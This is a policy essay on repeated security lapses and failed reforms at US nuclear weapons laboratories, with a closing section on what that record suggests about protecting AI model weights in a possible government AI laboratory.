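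On 21 May 2021, Sandia's operator, the Honeywell subsidiary National Technology and Engineering Solutions of Sandia, settled a case involving classified information on unapproved systems and a possible unauthorised disclosure (Department of Energy, *Settlement Agreement, National Technology and Engineering Solutions of Sandia, LLC*, 2021). Nineteen months later, the company received a preliminary notice of violation because people had brought unauthorised electronic equipment into security areas (Department of Energy, *Preliminary Notice of Violation*, 2022). On 29 July 2026, the department told the operator of Pantex, the weapons assembly plant, that it would investigate potential violations involving the improper protection of a classified desktop computer there (Department of Energy, *Notice of Intent to Investigate, PanTeXas Deterrence, LLC*, 2026).

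Hackers also got into NNSA networks through commercial software from SolarWinds in 2020 and Microsoft in 2025. These breaches were a different kind of failure from an employee or guard mishandling secrets.

#### What the fines were worth

The largest fine in the table, Sandia's $577,500, was about a fifth of what the University of California paid over the Quintana case. The NNSA also reduces penalties when a contractor corrects its faults, and it halved the Nevada operator's potential fine of $220,000. These reductions encourage contractors to fix problems quickly, but they also lower fines that are already small.

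The NNSA has extended the Honeywell subsidiary's contract at Sandia by up to ten years, through April 2037, without inviting other bids. The extension could be worth about $63.55 billion on top of the existing contract, according to Defense Daily's *NNSA Extends Sandia Management Contract By Up to 10 Years*, though that sum is not the company's profit. The company kept the contract despite the cases of 2021 and 2022, but the agency had much besides security to consider.

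### A third operator at Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Security lost its contract mainly over safety. Serious lapses had led to years-long closures of the laboratory's plutonium facility and the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an underground store for radioactive waste in New Mexico. The company could have earned a term lasting until 2026, but the NNSA replaced it in 2018.

The agency told bidders that the next operator had to improve the laboratory's culture. The winner, Triad National Security, was a nonprofit team of Battelle, Texas A&M University and the University of California. The government had thus changed operators twice since 2005 but kept the University of California both times.

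GAO found some improvement under Triad, according to ExchangeMonitor's *GAO finds that Los Alamos safety culture ‘needs improvement,’ according to NNSA* (2022). The company rewarded staff for good conduct as well as results, set up worker-led teams for environment, safety and security in each part of the laboratory, and let outside consultants examine how it worked. NNSA officials still thought the safety culture needed work.

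The plutonium facility had several radiation releases in Triad's first years. In August 2020 a worker flooded part of it with a wet vacuum he had not been trained to use, delaying work on plutonium pits by three weeks. The guard subcontractor also once fired live ammunition on the laboratory's range while someone was downrange.

Most of this evidence is about accidents, and a laboratory can become safer without getting better at keeping secrets. The employee who posed as a classifier worked for Triad.

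The clearest measured improvement was that fewer places needed the heaviest protection. Los Alamos had already concentrated its Category I material in one area, and in 2012 the NNSA finished removing such material from Livermore, where mock terrorists had once won an exercise. After its removal, that plutonium could not be stolen from Livermore even if the guards performed badly. Secrets are harder to consolidate because every designer needs access to some of them.

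### The Santa Barbara case

The most recent notice concerns the Special Technologies Laboratory in Santa Barbara, California, a satellite of the Nevada National Security Sites. Its staff develop instruments for testing the reliability of US weapons and for detecting foreign nuclear programmes. On 16 October 2026 the NNSA issued a preliminary notice to the laboratory's operator, Mission Support and Test Services, and proposed a penalty of $196,350. The Santa Barbara Independent reported that the agency cited one Level I violation, two at Level II and one at Level III.

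The notice concerned the processing of sensitive classified information on unapproved computers, according to World Journal's *加州核武實驗室 傳重大機密外洩*, a Chinese-language article based on a Daily Mail report. The Department of Energy (2025) had described the same fault when it told the operator that it was opening an investigation. Its letter and the later notice give this sequence:

- **March 2024:** the operator discovered the incident.
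- **5 August 2024:** the operator recorded in DOE's incident system that it had closed the case.
- **February 2025:** the operator reported the closure to DOE's intelligence and counterintelligence office.
- **10 to 12 June 2025:** DOE's enforcement staff visited the laboratory.
- **10 September 2025:** DOE announced a formal investigation.
- **16 October 2026:** the NNSA issued the preliminary notice.

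The incident was discovered in March 2024, but DOE's letter does not give the date the processing began. The operator closed its case within five months, and the government took more than two years after that to issue a notice. The counterintelligence office learned of the closure about six months after the operator had recorded it elsewhere. The office may have known about the incident itself much earlier, but it needs complete information quickly to work out whether a spy could have exploited such a lapse.

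Officials have not said what the information was or whether an unauthorised person gained access to it, and a Level I rating does not mean that anyone outside the laboratory saw it. The $196,350 penalty was a proposal, and the operator had 30 days after receiving the notice to contest the findings or seek a lower amount.

The same laboratory had also been slow to report an accident. On 2 June 2023 an indoor experiment with explosives unexpectedly destroyed the vessel meant to contain the blast. Local managers did not tell the facility manager until 16 March 2024, according to the Department of Energy (2024). The operator discovered the computer incident that same month, though DOE's letters do not connect the two. The accident was a safety matter, but the delay resembles the one at Los Alamos in 2000, when the people closest to a problem kept it from those responsible for dealing with it.

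### Fewer federal staff

While DOE was investigating the Santa Barbara case, the NNSA was losing the people who oversee its contractors. Its federal workforce fell nearly 12 percent, from 1,991 in the last quarter of 2024 to 1,755 in the first quarter of 2026, according to Defense Daily's account of an October 2026 GAO report. Over the same period, the agency's workload reached its highest level since the Cold War as it oversaw a modernisation programme that will cost roughly $200 billion over two decades. *GAO Finds Workforce Slump In Nuclear Weapons Agency* (Setty, 2026) reported that GAO also found the number of staff in mission-critical jobs was still falling.

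The NNSA was short of staff before the cuts. In May 2024, GAO found that the agency's planned staffing through fiscal 2026 was about 200 posts below what its own 2020 study had called for. The NNSA had been hiring, but the later departures exceeded its recent staffing gains.

Newhouse (2026) reports in *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions* that GAO found the NNSA had cut back its oversight of nuclear material security because of the staff losses. The finding does not show that the agency also reduced its checks on classified information. The NNSA's staffing figures exclude DOE's independent inspectors, who work outside the agency. But the headquarters checks on each site, which DOE accepted after the Y-12 break-in, need federal staff.

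## Why repeated reforms did not stop the lapses

After each scandal, officials mostly tried to fix the fault it had exposed. The table lists each major reform beside the next known problem it might have prevented.

| Reform | Fault it targeted | What went wrong next | Same fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999: computer controls at the laboratories | Copying classified files to portable media | 2000: two hard drives left a vault | No, though the fault returned in 2006 |
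| 2000: a separate agency, the NNSA | Unclear authority | 2000: the same two drives | Yes: officials disagreed about who was responsible |
| 2000: bar codes and sign-out records | No record of who had an item | 2003 and 2004: missing disks and a false inventory | Yes: records now existed, but they were unreliable |
| 2004 to 2005: central libraries and trained custodians | Poor tracking of disks | 2006: an archivist took copies home | No: the originals never left |
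| 2006: a new operator at Los Alamos | Weak management | 2006: the same removal | Yes: the company inherited the open ports |
| 2007 to 2008: compliance order and blocked ports | Copying, and access without a need to know | 2009: auditors found excess access on the classified network | Partly: access, but not copying |
| 2010: lighter federal oversight | Burdensome paperwork | 2012: the Y-12 break-in | No: the reform itself discouraged officials from ordering repairs |
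| 2012 to 2013: repairs and closer checks at Y-12 | Broken equipment and a poor response | Later audit: security systems still not integrated | Partly: the cameras worked, but the parts did not work together |

In five of the eight rows, the same fault came back, wholly or partly. Two of those five are hardly a fair test of the reforms, because the NNSA was about two months old when the team found its drives missing, and the new operator had run Los Alamos for eight weeks when Jessica Quintana took her documents home. The count also depends on how broadly one describes a fault, since "poor management" came back in every row but "an unlocked USB port" in almost none.

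Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, suggested one reason for this pattern in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). After a disaster, leaders have to show people that they are acting, even if nobody is sure what caused it. He was writing about the rush to hire guards for nuclear sites after September 2001, but officials responsible for Los Alamos were under the same pressure, and they could easily show Congress a bar code or a new contractor.

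### Divided authority

Divided authority explains the missing hard drives and the Y-12 break-in well. In 2000, officials gave conflicting answers about who was responsible for the emergency team's security. At Y-12, the guards relied on cameras that another company was supposed to repair.

Divided authority explains the thumb drive case less well. Different offices had given contradictory instructions about the scanners in Quintana's room, but managers at Los Alamos could have locked their own computer racks without asking anyone. In 2004, the custodians who falsified the inventory and the managers who certified it all worked for the same laboratory.

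Los Alamos also divided authority over computer security among its divisions. GAO called the result a "patchwork", according to Route Fifty's *Security lacking for Los Alamos classified network, GAO says* (2009).

Putting one office in charge makes it clear to Congress whom to blame for a lapse, but it doesn't stop the person in charge from neglecting security. At the NNSA, Sandra Finan found that officials who controlled both security requirements and spending had neglected the requirements.

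### Pay and self-assessment

The strongest evidence for blaming the contracts comes from Y-12, where federal officials based favourable ratings on the contractor's favourable reports about itself. Los Alamos had a milder version of the problem. In fiscal 2007, the year the police found Quintana's documents, the operator lost 65 percent of a leadership fee because of the breach. But it earned nearly 90 percent of its $2.7 million security fee, GAO reported. That fee mostly rewarded compliance, and a company can comply on paper without preventing an archivist from taking documents out on a thumb drive.

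DOE's independent inspectors criticised the way Los Alamos stored classified weapon parts in fiscal 2003, 2007 and 2008. But the NNSA's site office, which had to approve the unusual storage arrangements, never raised the problem independently in its own surveys.

However, the contracts cannot explain how the lapses began, because in 1999 and 2000 a nonprofit university ran Los Alamos and the contractor assurance system did not yet exist. DOE's own inspectors gave the laboratory their top rating a few months before the hard drives went missing.

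Some laboratory employees had almost the opposite complaint about pay. Many saw the new corporate managers as obsessed with the bonuses they could earn by avoiding safety and security lapses, according to Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who has studied American weapons scientists since 1987. A forum discussion, *and battery* (notyou, 2011), reproduces this passage from his article *The assault on Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2011). If so, the managers had a strong reason to care about security, but they could also have earned their bonuses by discouraging people from reporting lapses.

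### Scientists and rules

Many officials blamed the scientists. The Los Angeles Times (2004) reported that the laboratory's managers and members of Congress saw even employees' bumper stickers as evidence of a "cowboy culture" in which people treated the rules as a joke.

Brad Lee Holian, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos for 32 years, tried to test this claim in *Is There Really a Cowboy Culture of Arrogance at Los Alamos?* (2004) by comparing injury and illness rates at seven DOE laboratories and in private industry. He found that from 2000 Los Alamos had the best record among comparable laboratories and did better even than DuPont, a chemical company known for safety. He admitted that the evidence on security was only anecdotal, but argued that people who work safely probably also handle secrets carefully.

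Lee McAtee, who led the laboratory's health and safety division, disputed the numbers in Physics Today's *Los Alamos Workers Debate the Lab's Safety, Morale, and Leadership* (2005). In July 2004 Los Alamos had 1.9 injuries per 100 person-years, compared with an average of 1.7 for DOE's research contractors. The Los Alamos rate had fallen from 6.0 in 1996 to 1.5 in 2001 before rising again. In the same exchange, a safety consultant to the laboratory called its record good but counted 250 to 300 significant injuries a year. Holian (2005) replied that scientists probably cared more about injuries than managers did, because scientists were the ones at risk.

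McAtee's figures weaken Holian's claim that Los Alamos was a leader in safety, but they don't establish that its scientists were careless with secrets, because an injury rate is a poor guide to whether people sign for disks. Holian gave better evidence in passing when he noted that Sandia and DOE's Albuquerque office had also been unable to find classified media the previous year, and nobody had called their staff cowboys.

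Laboratory culture could explain the three-week silence about the hard drives, and perhaps the attempt to cover up the 2004 mistakes. It doesn't explain the lapse at Y-12, where the people who failed to respond were guards at a factory, or the one involving Quintana, an archivist working to a deadline. Los Alamos later analysed years of inspectors' findings on information and computer security and traced 76 percent of them to inadequate policies, procedures or management controls. The new operator had some interest in blaming its predecessor's management, but the result matches what outside investigators found in the vault where Quintana worked.

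Bad rules can also create the resentment that officials then complain about. In the summer of 2000 Gusterson visited one of the country's most senior warhead designers and found him stamping "secret" on the second-to-last page of every report in his locked cabinets. The last page already had the stamp, but a new order required another in case that page fell off. A designer made to do this may well take the next security rule less seriously, even if it is sensible.

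#### Gusterson's alternative

Gusterson thought the layout of Los Alamos and its storage rules explained the missing disks better than arrogance did. He wrote that Los Alamos scientists worked on several mesas but had to keep disks in a central repository, so disks were always in transit. Livermore had moved much of its classified data to a secure network, did not require a central repository and did not have the same trouble.

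His general point is persuasive, and NNSA security officials also thought that the distances at Los Alamos led to too many handovers. But several facts do not fit his account. Before the 2004 shutdown, Los Alamos kept its accountable media in 733 rooms, and it created the central libraries to fix this. The hard drives that vanished in 2000 turned up down the hall from their vault, so they had not been lost while being moved between mesas. GAO also reported in 1991 that Livermore could not find over 10,000 classified documents.

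### Repairs that nobody tested

DOE requires a laboratory's plan for correcting each fault that inspectors find to include a root-cause analysis, a risk assessment and a comparison of the remedy's costs and benefits. GAO reported in 2003 that these plans often did not meet DOE's requirements. In fiscal 2007 inspectors found that some plans at Los Alamos had no risk assessment. A year later they found that some root-cause analyses were too weak to identify what was wrong.

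Meanwhile, the NNSA used financial incentives to reward speed. In fiscal 2007 it offered the operator over $1 million to complete its corrections on schedule, but the operator missed the target. The following year it offered up to $357,000 for closing correction plans quickly and on time. The operator could earn that money even if the corrections did not fix the problems.

Measures of progress could be just as misleading. Los Alamos closed 77 facilities in fiscal 2007 and exceeded its target for shrinking the site, but only two had contained anything classified. One was an administrative building with six vault-type rooms, and the laboratory replaced it with a new building that had 11. Laboratory officials said the new building met more modern security standards, which may be true, but the square footage removed was almost no indication of whether secrets were safer.

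Untested repairs explain more of the cases in the table than any other explanation does. Nobody checked that the 1999 copying controls had reached Quintana's room or that the 2004 inventory was genuine, and inspectors did not vigorously follow up on the weaknesses they found at Y-12 in 2009.

Poor follow-up explains why old faults survive, but it does little to explain new ones. DOE had deliberately dropped its tracking rules before the hard drives went missing, so that lapse did not come from an old fault wrongly declared fixed.

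### Smaller devices

The explanation that technology outpaced the rules fits one case well, because DOE's 1999 controls were older than the thumb drive that Quintana used. But the laboratory's computer specialists already knew that open ports were dangerous. They had no common method of dealing with the danger, and nobody required them to find one.

The other cases fit this explanation poorly. The hard drives that went missing in 2000 were ordinary laptop parts, and DOE had relaxed its rules for tracking such items years earlier. The Y-12 protesters used small hammers and fence-cutting tools.

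Technology was also part of the remedy. In a notice about its conversion to "diskless" computing, Los Alamos National Laboratory said that classified offices would no longer be able to write to portable media, and that all such media would be kept in places with controlled access. If Gusterson was right, Livermore had already put much of its classified data on such a system, so the technology already existed.

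Officials at Los Alamos acknowledged that this replaced a physical risk with a computer one. An intruder on a network may be able to reach far more data than a lost disk would hold. The network was not secure enough for this added role. GAO found that an insider might be able to guess other people's passwords and that users could open more files than their jobs required, according to Nextgov's *Los Alamos National Lab again under fire for weak computer security* (2009).

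### When extra protection backfires

A natural response to any of these failures is to add more guards, checks or inspectors. Sagan identified three ways in which this can make a site less secure:

- **Common-mode error:** several safeguards share a weakness and fail together. A larger guard force also has a greater chance of including someone who is working with the attackers.
- **Social shirking:** each person makes less effort because others are supposed to be watching.
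- **Overcompensation:** people feel safer and take more risks elsewhere.

Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, examined the shirking argument in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004). Suppose one guard working alone has a 75 percent chance of stopping an attack. In Sagan's example, each added guard lowers every guard's chance by 15 percentage points. With two guards, each has a 60 percent chance. If they act independently, both fail 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 percent of the time, so at least one succeeds 84 percent of the time. Adding a third guard slightly lowers the force's overall chance of stopping an attack, and with six guards that chance is zero.

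Bunn then changed one assumption. Instead of subtracting 15 points for each new guard, he multiplied everyone's chance by 0.85. The formula for the whole force, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is each guard's chance and *n* is the number of guards, gives very different results in the two versions:

| Guards | Chance of stopping the attack, subtracting 15 points | Chance of stopping the attack, multiplying by 0.85 |
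|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% |

No published data could settle which version was more accurate. Bunn thought the second more plausible because experienced operators around the world use large guard forces. He added that guards who expect to win are more likely to stand and fight, and that a bigger force allows two people to be present for every critical task. But a site that hires in a hurry may lower its standards or exhaust its existing guards.

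A simulation in Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* (2008) supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms, including common-mode error. Because the simulation started from Sagan's hypotheses, it can show that they are consistent with each other but not how strong the mechanisms' effects are at a real site. Sagan warned about adding guards but did not recommend against it.

Overcompensation describes the failure at Y-12 better than shirking does. Officials expected new technology to do some of the guards' work, and assumed that a site able to defeat terrorists could handle any smaller threat. The guards' response resembled shirking, but the constant false alarms would explain much of their behaviour even if each officer had been alone. Managers had also cut patrols before the break-in, so the plant is a poor example of too many guards.

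Sagan's ideas apply most clearly to the people who were supposed to oversee Y-12. Bunn pointed out that the same issues arise wherever managers decide how many people to assign to a critical task. On paper, the plant had several layers of oversight, but they all relied on the contractor's assessment of itself. One mistake in that assessment could mislead every layer, which is a common-mode error. One person walking the fence and testing the cameras could have added much more than another reader of the same reports.

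#### Trusted people

In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, Bunn and Sagan (2014) discussed insiders, the employees who can steal or leak because an organisation trusts them. They warned managers about a "halo effect", the tendency to assume that well-liked colleagues must be trustworthy. They also treated guards as potential insider threats. Guards had committed 41 percent of the insider thefts in one database of guarded sites outside the nuclear industry.

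The 26 people with unrestricted access to the Los Alamos vault in 2000 may all have been trustworthy, but the laboratory had no record with which to check. CISAC's *Insider threats biggest challenge to nuclear security* lists two other lessons from the guide that closely fit the weapons sites: managers should not assume that people follow security rules, or that only malicious insiders matter. Quintana apparently wanted to finish an index, but she still put the documents at risk.

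In a 2017 interview with Stanford News, Sagan said that events that are unlikely on any one day become very likely over time. Suppose, for illustration, that a site has a one in 1,000 chance of a serious lapse each day. Its chance of at least one over five years is about 84 percent. If a reform halves the daily risk, the five-year chance is still about 60 percent. A lapse after a reform is therefore weak evidence that the reform did nothing, although a recurrence of the fault it targeted is much stronger evidence.

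### The critics of the reforms

Gusterson, Holian and some other scientists thought the government had misjudged the problem from the beginning. Nobody has proved that a foreign power gained anything from Lee's tapes, the missing hard drives or Quintana's documents, and the Y-12 protesters took nothing. Holian wrote that, on the public evidence, any secrets China had obtained almost certainly came from somewhere other than Los Alamos.

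Some of the lapses were also smaller than they first appeared. The two disks behind the 2004 shutdown had never existed. In the 2002 purchasing scandal, investigators at the laboratory had told the press of millions of dollars in alleged fraud. According to Holian, two people pleaded guilty, and the court case involved between $120,000 and $200,000. Even the hard drives, in Gusterson's view, had probably been kept in a scientist's office safe, like overdue library books.

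The critics had a political explanation for the alarm. Holian thought opponents of nuclear weapons disliked Los Alamos for making the bombs, while people on the right distrusted a weapons laboratory that had academic freedom and foreign visitors. He wrote that Republican leaders wanted to connect a Chinese spy to the Clinton administration, and that the administration then joined in. Gusterson added that complaints about arrogant scientists suited politicians better than a dull investigation of storage rooms and working practices.

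The reforms harmed science as well as costing taxpayers money. Gusterson reported that after the drives disappeared, FBI agents took over scientists' offices and sometimes got people out of bed at night and drove them two hours to Albuquerque for questioning. In 2011, scientists told him that morale was the worst in the laboratory's history. At Livermore, under new management, the number of peer-reviewed articles fell from 1,400 in 2005 to about 800 in 2010, according to figures that notyou reproduced. John Richter complained in a letter to APS that the 2004 shutdown had idled 12,000 people when only 19 seemed to be at fault.

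Rhon Keinigs, another Los Alamos scientist, told Physics Today that the people he worked with were all "very cognizant of security issues". In the same article, Holian suggested spending one day on safety and another on security instead of closing for two months.

The critics make a persuasive case against the 2004 shutdown, which stopped much low-risk work. They also argue convincingly that several politicians claimed more than the evidence supported.

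Their argument about harm is weaker. The lack of proof that a foreign country gained anything does not show that nothing leaked, because a competent spy would probably leave none. Sagan told Stanford News that foreign intelligence agencies had obtained classified weapons information from insiders at both Los Alamos and Livermore. Holian himself mentioned Klaus Fuchs, the British physicist who gave the Soviet Union secrets from wartime Los Alamos. The danger of spying was real, although neither Sagan nor Holian showed that a spy was involved in the cases since 1999.

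Gusterson was also too confident about the repairs. He wrote that Los Alamos, by removing floppy drives, had immediately fixed the weakness Lee exploited, and that nobody else could ever copy weapons codes as Lee had. But in 2006, five years before his article was published, Quintana copied classified files from a laboratory computer to a portable device, although she was not after codes.

The harm to science is real but hard to measure. Livermore's article count fell by over 40 percent, but changes in staff, budgets or the amount of secret work could have caused part of the drop. One of the letter writers told APS that little interesting physics took place at Los Alamos any more and blamed office politics.

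The New Mexico weekly Alibi recommended Gusterson's article as a thorough debunking, but noted that some people called him the scientists' "sock puppet". That insult doesn't answer his argument. The 733 storage rooms and Quintana's thumb drive are better reasons to doubt parts of it.

### What a count of 57 incidents can show

Critics and reformers could both have used better numbers. The most complete public figure is GAO's count of 57 incidents at Los Alamos over 57 months, from October 2002 to June 2007. To see what it means, it helps to break such a count into four parts:

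> reported incidents = opportunities × lapse rate × share detected × share reported

GAO could observe only the 57 lapses that the laboratory detected and reported, and the true number can't be determined from that count alone. It would be 114 if the laboratory detected and reported half of its lapses, and 1,140 if it detected and reported one in 20.

The number of opportunities for a lapse matters just as much. In 2004 over 4,500 employees had direct daily access to accountable media. If each worked 220 days a year, they had about 4.7 million working days of access over the period, or one reported incident for every 82,500 days. By that measure lapses seem rare. The calculation is rough, because it leaves out people who worked only with other classified material, and a single working day can include dozens of chances to make a mistake. It also counts all mistakes equally, although one stolen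 warhead design could do more damage than many mislaid floppy disks.

A change in detection can even reverse the apparent trend, as in this invented example:

| | Actual lapses | Share detected and reported | Reported incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a reform | 20 | 25% | 5 |
| After a reform | 12 | 75% | 9 |

The reform cut lapses by 40 percent, but the official count nearly doubled. A manager who frightens employees out of reporting lapses can lower the count even as lapses increase.

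Los Alamos also reduced the number of items it could lose, cutting its accountable media from 87,000 pieces to about 4,300 between 2003 and 2008. Even if employees had been as careless with each piece as before, losses would have fallen by about 95 percent. That would have been a real improvement in the safety of disks, but it would not have meant that employees had become more careful or that the information was safe after the laboratory moved it to the network.

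The incomplete last year could also explain some of the fall in incidents that laboratory officials cited as progress. It covered only nine months, so a steady rate of one incident a month would have produced nine incidents, compared with 12 in a full year. If incidents were independent and averaged 12 a year, chance would often produce as few as nine or as many as 15 in a year, even if security did not change.

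By this count, Los Alamos had reason to suspect a disclosure at least 57 times, and 37 of the cases involved weapons data. The reforms therefore had not stopped all lapses. The count cannot be used to estimate how often a spy succeeded, and ranking Los Alamos against Livermore would require comparable figures for both.

### False alarms and undetected thefts

The public record makes ordinary carelessness look more harmful than it was. GAO's count of 57 incidents included suspected as well as confirmed disclosures. In 2004, newspapers reported for weeks that two disks were missing before anyone established that the disks had never existed. Auditors look for faults and Congress holds hearings about failures, but nobody publishes reports about the many days when staff followed the rules.

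Incident counts can miss deliberate theft, because a competent thief tries to leave no trace. Even Quintana's removal, which was not espionage, came to light only by accident. Inspectors also criticised Los Alamos for failing to identify some concerns about nuclear material because they fell below DOE's reporting threshold. In one case, staff did not record a new container of accountable nuclear material within the required time. The Inspector General said someone could have diverted it without any record that it had ever existed. There was no evidence that anyone did, and DOE's database contained no reported loss of such material during the period.

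Secrecy hides other failures. POGO reported that the defenders failed more than half the time, according to people who had conducted mock attacks on the sites, but the exact figure was classified. In one exercise, Navy SEALs "stole" enough material for several weapons from the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado. In another, mock terrorists at Los Alamos had enough time to build a crude nuclear device. POGO campaigns on these issues, and outsiders cannot check its figure. Exercises can also be harder than a likely attack, or easier because the guards know one is coming.

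The sites also lack a good way to learn from failures elsewhere. Bunn and Sagan noted that nuclear operators routinely share reports of safety accidents through international organisations, but that nothing comparable exists for security.

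## What the record says about a government AI laboratory

A government AI laboratory would have to protect its model weights, the files of numbers that make a trained AI model run. Training a leading model is very expensive, but a thief who has the weights needs only enough computer chips to run them. Some people argue that the government could keep these files from a determined foreign state and that private companies cannot. The record of the weapons laboratories is a partial test of that claim.

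### The case for government control

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential version of the argument in 2024. In *Lock Down the Labs*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that AI companies measured their security against "random tech startups" when they should have measured it against national defence projects. He thought they could barely stop amateur hackers but would have to face the full force of Chinese espionage. He also argued that they did not have years to prepare, because they were already developing the techniques that later models would depend on.

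In a June 2024 interview quoted in *Control Plane*, Aschenbrenner predicted that a joint venture between the government, AI companies and cloud providers, rather than an ordinary government department, would build the models. He said intelligence agencies would at least have to run the security.

The argument requires the government to be better than companies at only some parts of security. A company can hire good engineers and guards, but it can't spy on a foreign intelligence service to learn its plans. The company also pays the full cost of security, while much of the harm from a theft would fall on other people. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a summary of a talk, estimates that protection against the most capable states could take five years of research and a massive investment. Companies therefore have little incentive to attempt it. The RAND Corporation, a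 research organisation, found that stopping theft by such states may be impossible without government assistance, according to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025).

But the government could warn a company about an attack or vet its staff without owning the company, so RAND's finding supports government involvement more than it does a government laboratory.

Others have called for government control for different reasons. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. The commission's goal, as quoted in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, was to win a race.

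In early March 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", though he thought this unlikely on the current trajectory, SoylentNews reported. Around the same time the Defense Department threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law that can force companies to accept government contracts, against OpenAI's rival Anthropic. In October 2026 the journalist Spencer Ackerman called for outright nationalisation in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*. He was concerned about leaving so dangerous a technology in the hands of "oligarchs", rather than about theft.

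Senator Bernie Sanders proposed public ownership without a government laboratory. *America's New AI and Quantum Tech Strategy* describes his June 2026 plan, under which the largest AI companies would pay a one-time 50 percent tax in stock and the government would get votes and board seats. OpenAI suggested a 5 percent government stake. Under either plan, the companies' current employees could remain responsible for securing the same computers.

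### The case against

Adam Thierer opposed government control on principle in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026). He wrote that every major technological revolution brings calls for central management in the name of safety or security. This is a reason to be suspicious of such calls, but it does not show who would guard AI model weights better.

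*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research group Forethought, compares several competing projects with a single one closely tied to the US government. The group thought a single project would probably be harder to steal from, because it would have fewer security systems to defend and more money to spend on each. But it would also be a more valuable target, and China might attack it harder and earlier. Forethought could not say which effect would be larger.

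Whether a single project would be safer than several companies depends on how much greater its risk of theft would be than each company's. Suppose, for illustration, that three companies have equally good models and each has a 10 percent chance of losing its weights in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent. A single project would be safer if its own risk stayed below 27 percent. If its risk were three times each company's, or 30 percent, it would be slightly less safe than the three together.

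Some weaknesses increase with the number of projects, but others increase with the number of people and buildings, so one very large project could be harder to defend than several small ones. Los Alamos had that problem before it moved its disks into central libraries. Forethought also noted that the government could provide strong security to several private projects or require them to have it.

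Forethought considered centralisation more likely to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which would have both the skill and a stronger motive. It tentatively concluded that a single project would do more harm than good, mainly by concentrating power. A reader could accept that conclusion and still think the government would protect model weights better.

### AI at the weapons laboratories

The government already has some experience guarding a commercial model. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos that researchers from all three weapons laboratories share. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) says the work would range from disease treatment to nuclear security. For the nuclear work, OpenAI promised to review uses selectively and to have its researchers with security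 clearances give advice.

In May 2025, an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of the company's o3 model, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that the model was running on a classified network by August. Researchers use it from their desktop computers. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at the laboratory, told Vox he was surprised how quickly people came to depend on it.

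When Los Alamos moved its Venado supercomputer to the secure network, a number of ongoing scientific projects lost access to it. The laboratory planned two more supercomputers, one for weapons research and the other for less sensitive science.

Sandia National Laboratories' *SandiaAI chat* describes a separate copy of ChatGPT that the laboratory set up in its own section of Microsoft's cloud so that employees could ask sensitive but unclassified questions. The arrangement is meant to protect those questions rather than OpenAI's model weights, but protecting weights is what matters for a government AI laboratory.

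The Genesis Mission is larger. President Trump's order of 24 November, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), told DOE to build a computing platform and use federal scientific data to train AI models for research. Vox put the initiative's cost at $320 million. The order compares the effort to the Manhattan Project, though it is nearly the opposite in inviting companies, universities, fellows and interns to take part. DOE must set strict cybersecurity standards for outside collaborators and vet everyone who seeks access.

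Jacob Wentz's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that as the laboratories become harder to break into, spies will turn to the labs' less careful AI partners. An attack on a commercial model could also look like an attack on nuclear systems and provoke a much stronger response than the thief expected.

OpenAI kept its own copy of o3 when it supplied the model to Los Alamos, so even perfect security around the laboratory's Venado supercomputer would leave a thief free to try the company instead. Los Alamos does not develop leading general-purpose models itself. Aric Hagberg, who leads its computational sciences division, told Vox that "we find ourselves not in a leadership role here".

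### How well the comparison fits

Government security methods may not all suit AI. *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and model weights, raises this question about the highest level of protection. The weapons laboratories' record is a better guide to some parts of securing an AI laboratory than to others.

#### Weapons data and weights

A spy can memorise a single page that gives away something important about a warhead, but a model's weights are too large to memorise. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* notes that the files can run to terabytes but are trivial to copy for someone with an unrestricted connection. Their size therefore helps the defender only if the laboratory limits how fast data can leave.

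Suppose that the weights take up two terabytes, which is 16 trillion bits. Dividing by the speed of the connection gives the time a thief would need:

| Outgoing speed | Time to send the weights |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days |

The nuclear record is too pessimistic a guide to protecting model weights, because a laboratory can slow their theft by limiting how fast data leaves its network. At the lowest speed, it would have about six months to notice the theft, while a warhead drawing could still get out in seconds. The limit would not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a portable drive.

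The research methods behind a model are more like weapons data. Limits on file transfers can't stop an employee from remembering a better way to train a model and explaining it to a new employer. The nuclear laboratories' record is probably a roughly accurate guide to how well a government AI laboratory would protect these secrets.

The weapons laboratories' record understates the consequences of a theft from an AI laboratory. A country that steals a warhead design still has to obtain plutonium or highly enriched uranium and build the weapon, while one that steals model weights needs chips, which may be scarce but have many other uses. More thieves would also know how to use what they stole. Geoff Fairchild of Los Alamos told Vox that only a handful of people understood the science in the early nuclear period, whereas much AI development now takes place in the open.

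#### People and machines

Thousands of Los Alamos employees could handle accountable media in 2004. An AI laboratory could let as many people use a model but allow only a few to copy its weights, because users need only send questions and receive answers. The nuclear record therefore overstates the risk from ordinary users. It is a better guide to the risk from researchers who train and alter models, because they need closer access, as the weapons designers in X Division did.

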